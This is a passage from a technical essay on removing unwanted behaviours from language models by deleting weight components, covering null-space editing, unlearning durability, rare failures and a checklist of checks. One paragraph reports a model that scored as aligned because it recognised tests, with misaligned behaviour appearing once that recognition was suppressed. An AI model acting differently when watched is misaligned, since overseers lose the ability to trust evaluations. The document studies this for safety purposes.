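An invertible map M within the group changes Dₖ to DₖM and Bₖᵀ to M⁻¹Bₖᵀ, which leaves the product DₖBₖᵀ unchanged. The theorem therefore determines which matrix to subtract, but not any single direction inside the group. Explaining what each direction does requires a further assumption, such as the sparse mixing that Zheng and colleagues assume to remove rotation indeterminacy in nonlinear ICA.

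Deletion can therefore require less than interpretation does, but only if nothing else uses the block. As the matrix (1, 1) showed, the algebra can't establish this, so the engineer has to delete the block and measure what else changes.

### Coverage

The data used to find a component limit what we can know about it. Suppose the inputs in that data span a subspace S, and let N be any matrix that maps every vector in S to zero. Adding N to the component doesn't change its response to any of those inputs, so the fit can't determine N. But on an input x outside S, deleting the component with N added changes the output by an extra −Nx, which can be any vector, depending on N.

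Let S be the span of the activations that a matrix receives on the chosen prompts. We can add any vector perpendicular to S to the read direction v of a component uvᵀ without changing the component's output on those prompts. Two prompts of three tokens each produce at most six activations for a given matrix, so in a space of 768 dimensions they leave v unconstrained in at least 762. Vigouroux and Sharkey give this as the reason for including ordinary text in targeted decomposition.

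Choosing the smallest v that fits doesn't solve the problem. If the only input is d₁ = (1, −0.75), the smallest read direction with a response of 1 is d₁ divided by its squared length, or (0.64, −0.48). This is the same projection edit that made d₂ trigger behavior 1. The method favors a small vector, but the network's actual read direction may not be the smallest one that fits.

Coverage is also a matter of degree. If the inputs vary by only 0.01 along some direction, and the fit tolerates errors of 0.01 in the response, then v can be wrong by 1 along that direction. An unusual prompt that moves the activation by one unit along it would produce the full unwanted output. An engineer can look for such activations in a large sample of ordinary text by computing how much of each activation lies outside S or in directions along which the fitting data barely vary. This check can't detect an unknown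 trigger that is also missing from that sample.

### Null-space constraints

If we know which inputs an edit must not affect, we can build that requirement into the edit. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, do this for edits that replace facts in a language model. Let the columns of K₀ be the inputs to protect. An edit Δ leaves the layer's output on all of them unchanged if ΔK₀ = 0. To find such edits, the method computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, keeps those with an eigenvalue of zero as the columns of a matrix Û, and forms the projection

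P = ÛÛᵀ.

It then restricts the edit to the form ΔP. Since PK₀ = 0, we have (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

This can repair the edit that projects out d₁. If we protect d₂ = (0, 1.25), P keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero. It turns the read direction (0.64, −0.48) into (0.64, 0), which is a multiple of the correct b₁. The output on d₂ is exactly right, but 36 percent of behavior 1 remains on d₁. Scaling up the edit to remove the rest gives a₁b₁ᵀ, the perfect edit.

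The projection first weakened the removal, because d₁ and d₂ overlap. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the same weakening in language models when the input being edited has a large component in the protected directions. If the input lies entirely within those directions, no constrained edit can change the model's response to it.

In practice, the exact constraint usually allows no edit at all. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, point out that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has no zero eigenvalues. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia and treat eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. With a threshold τ, the constraint guarantees only that

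‖ΔPK₀‖² ≤ τ ‖ΔP‖²,

so the squared change in output, summed over the protected inputs, can grow with the squared size of the edit. When Liu and colleagues made 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, this leakage kept growing and often exceeded that of MEMIT, an older method without the projection.

Limiting the size of an edit may matter more than projecting it. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that only a few dozen directions in Llama 3 8B exceeded the threshold for protection, so the projection matrix P was almost the identity. Switching off the projection hardly changed the results, whereas changing the penalty on edit size changed them greatly. When they lowered the threshold to protect more directions, unrelated answers were better preserved but more edits failed.

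The constraint also protects only what the sample contains. It keeps the edit out of the directions that the sample uses, which concentrates the change in the remaining directions, and an unsampled behavior may depend on those. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed most of the original results, with stable performance up to 3,000 edits. Performance declined after about 5,000, and large-scale editing also damaged the models' refusals of unsafe requests. A sample of Wikipedia facts probably wouldn't protect refusals, but the experiment doesn't establish that the choice of sample caused the damage.

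Researchers have since applied the constraint to removal. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) restricts the edit to directions that the representations of retained knowledge do not use. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) does something similar with LoRA, but its theoretical guarantee is first-order, so it holds only approximately and for small changes. Estimating the protected directions can also take a long time. *LOKI* (2026) reports about 56 hours on one high-end processor for Llama 3 8B.

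### Copies and retraining

Even a perfectly accurate deletion is incomplete if a backup can still produce the behavior. An engineer should search the model again after each deletion, because a backup may have no measurable effect until the original is gone.

If other people can retrain the model, the deletion must also be durable. No edit can prevent someone from teaching the behavior from scratch, so a reasonable standard is that the edited model should not relearn the behavior much faster than a similar model that never had it. Xiao and colleagues found that retraining mostly reverses changes along high-variance directions, which suggests that edits along those directions are likely to fail this test.

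Some evidence suggests that editing the right weights makes unlearning more durable. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group could change only that group's random 5 percent of the eligible weights, so the researchers knew which weights stored its details. They then applied unlearning methods to three of the groups and scored how well each method's changes picked out the right weights, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation.

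In a model with one billion parameters, a method called SimNPO suppressed email addresses almost as well as a method that had been given their correct locations in the weights, though SimNPO scored only 0.515 for location and the informed method scored 0.915. Boglioni and colleagues then retrained the models on other people's details and prompted them 200 times for each forgotten person. The informed method leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO resisted retraining equally well for phone numbers and driver's licenses, so precise location helped only in some cases. The experiment also confined each group's details to known weights, whereas ordinary training may spread them much more widely.

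An engineer could use the same idea to test a decomposition method. They would train a harmless behavior into a copy of the model through one known component, continue training on other data with that component fixed, and check whether the method recovers the component. This measures α and β directly. A planted component may be easier to find than a natural one, so failing this test is more informative than passing it.

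### Judging an edit by its effects

One could object that these requirements don't matter if the edited model behaves well. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues for judging research by objective tasks with empirical feedback, and considers near-complete reverse-engineering of networks far out of reach. On this view, an engineer should compare edits by what they remove and what they damage, regardless of the basis they came from. The emoticon experiment supports this, since an adapter trained on enough examples outperformed the component edit.

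Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, also show that an edit can work well without targeting a special location. They tried to make a language model answer more truthfully by changing the output of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple editing method, heads chosen because they seemed to represent truthfulness worked much better than random ones. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads were often just as good. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them each worked about as well as a trained edit that wasn't restricted to particular heads.

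A successful edit is very weak evidence for the basis used to make it. Deleting a fixed component is a somewhat stronger test than training an edit, because the deletion can't be adjusted until it works. But Méloux and colleagues found that incompatible explanations can pass the same strict causal tests.

The effects-only view is convincing for inputs that someone has tested, but less so for rare inputs, which testing can miss. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) considers failures so rare that a million test prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred. If a million randomly chosen prompts produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about three in a million, which allows up to about 30,000 failures in ten billion prompts. This bound also assumes that the test prompts resemble those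 in use.

The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) can extend such tests. It measures the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behavior, then extrapolates from the highest probabilities to up to a thousand times as many queries. But forecasts of this kind tend to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the tests lack (*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*), and a backdoor trigger is such an input.

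A model may also behave differently during tests. DeepMind's team describes how Anthropic's alignment tests found no misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent. Behavioral tests alone had been misleading, but the edit that exposed the problem was useful without any proof that its direction was unique.

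Subtracting ûv̂ᵀ has no effect on any activation perpendicular to v̂, the edit's read direction. An engineer can therefore record v̂ · x while the model is in use and inspect the untested inputs on which the edit has a large effect. This works for any rank-one edit, but if the component is accurate, those inputs should mostly be ones that call for the unwanted behavior.

### Checks for a proposed deletion

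The checks below start with those that don't require editing the model being examined. The engineer should set limits on acceptable damage before seeing the results.

| Check | Result that fails it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rewrite the weights without changing the network's function, for example by rescaling neurons, and run the method again | The proposed deletion has a different effect | Theorem: the function doesn't determine the edit |
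| 2. Repeat the method with new seeds and new data | The deletions have different effects, even for whole blocks | Measurement |
| 3. Plant a known component in a copy of the model and try to recover it | cos α cos β is 1/2 or less | Theorem for the threshold, measurement for the angles |
| 4. Compare ordinary activations with the data used to find the component | The component responds strongly to parts of them that those data barely cover | Theorem for the risk, judgment for the limit |
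| 5. Separate behaviors that usually occur together, using prompts that call for only one | The component changes the output for the behavior to be kept | Measurement |
| 6. Delete the component, and separately delete random and rotated components of the same size | The behavior survives in new wordings or languages, or the control deletions work equally well | Measurement |
| 7. Measure changes on ordinary text and related tasks, including the largest changes | Damage exceeds the limit | Measurement, with a limit set by judgment |
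| 8. Search the edited model for other components that produce the behavior | A backup restores it | Measurement |
| 9. Retrain the edited model on related examples | It relearns the behavior much faster than a similar model that never had it | Measurement, with a limit set by judgment |

If single components vary between runs but the whole block is stable, the engineer can propose deleting the block and repeat the remaining checks. If coverage is poor, the engineer needs more varied data. If the behavior to remove and a behavior to keep depend on the same component, a better basis won't help, and the engineer has to accept damage to the behavior being kept or retrain the model so that the two no longer share that component.
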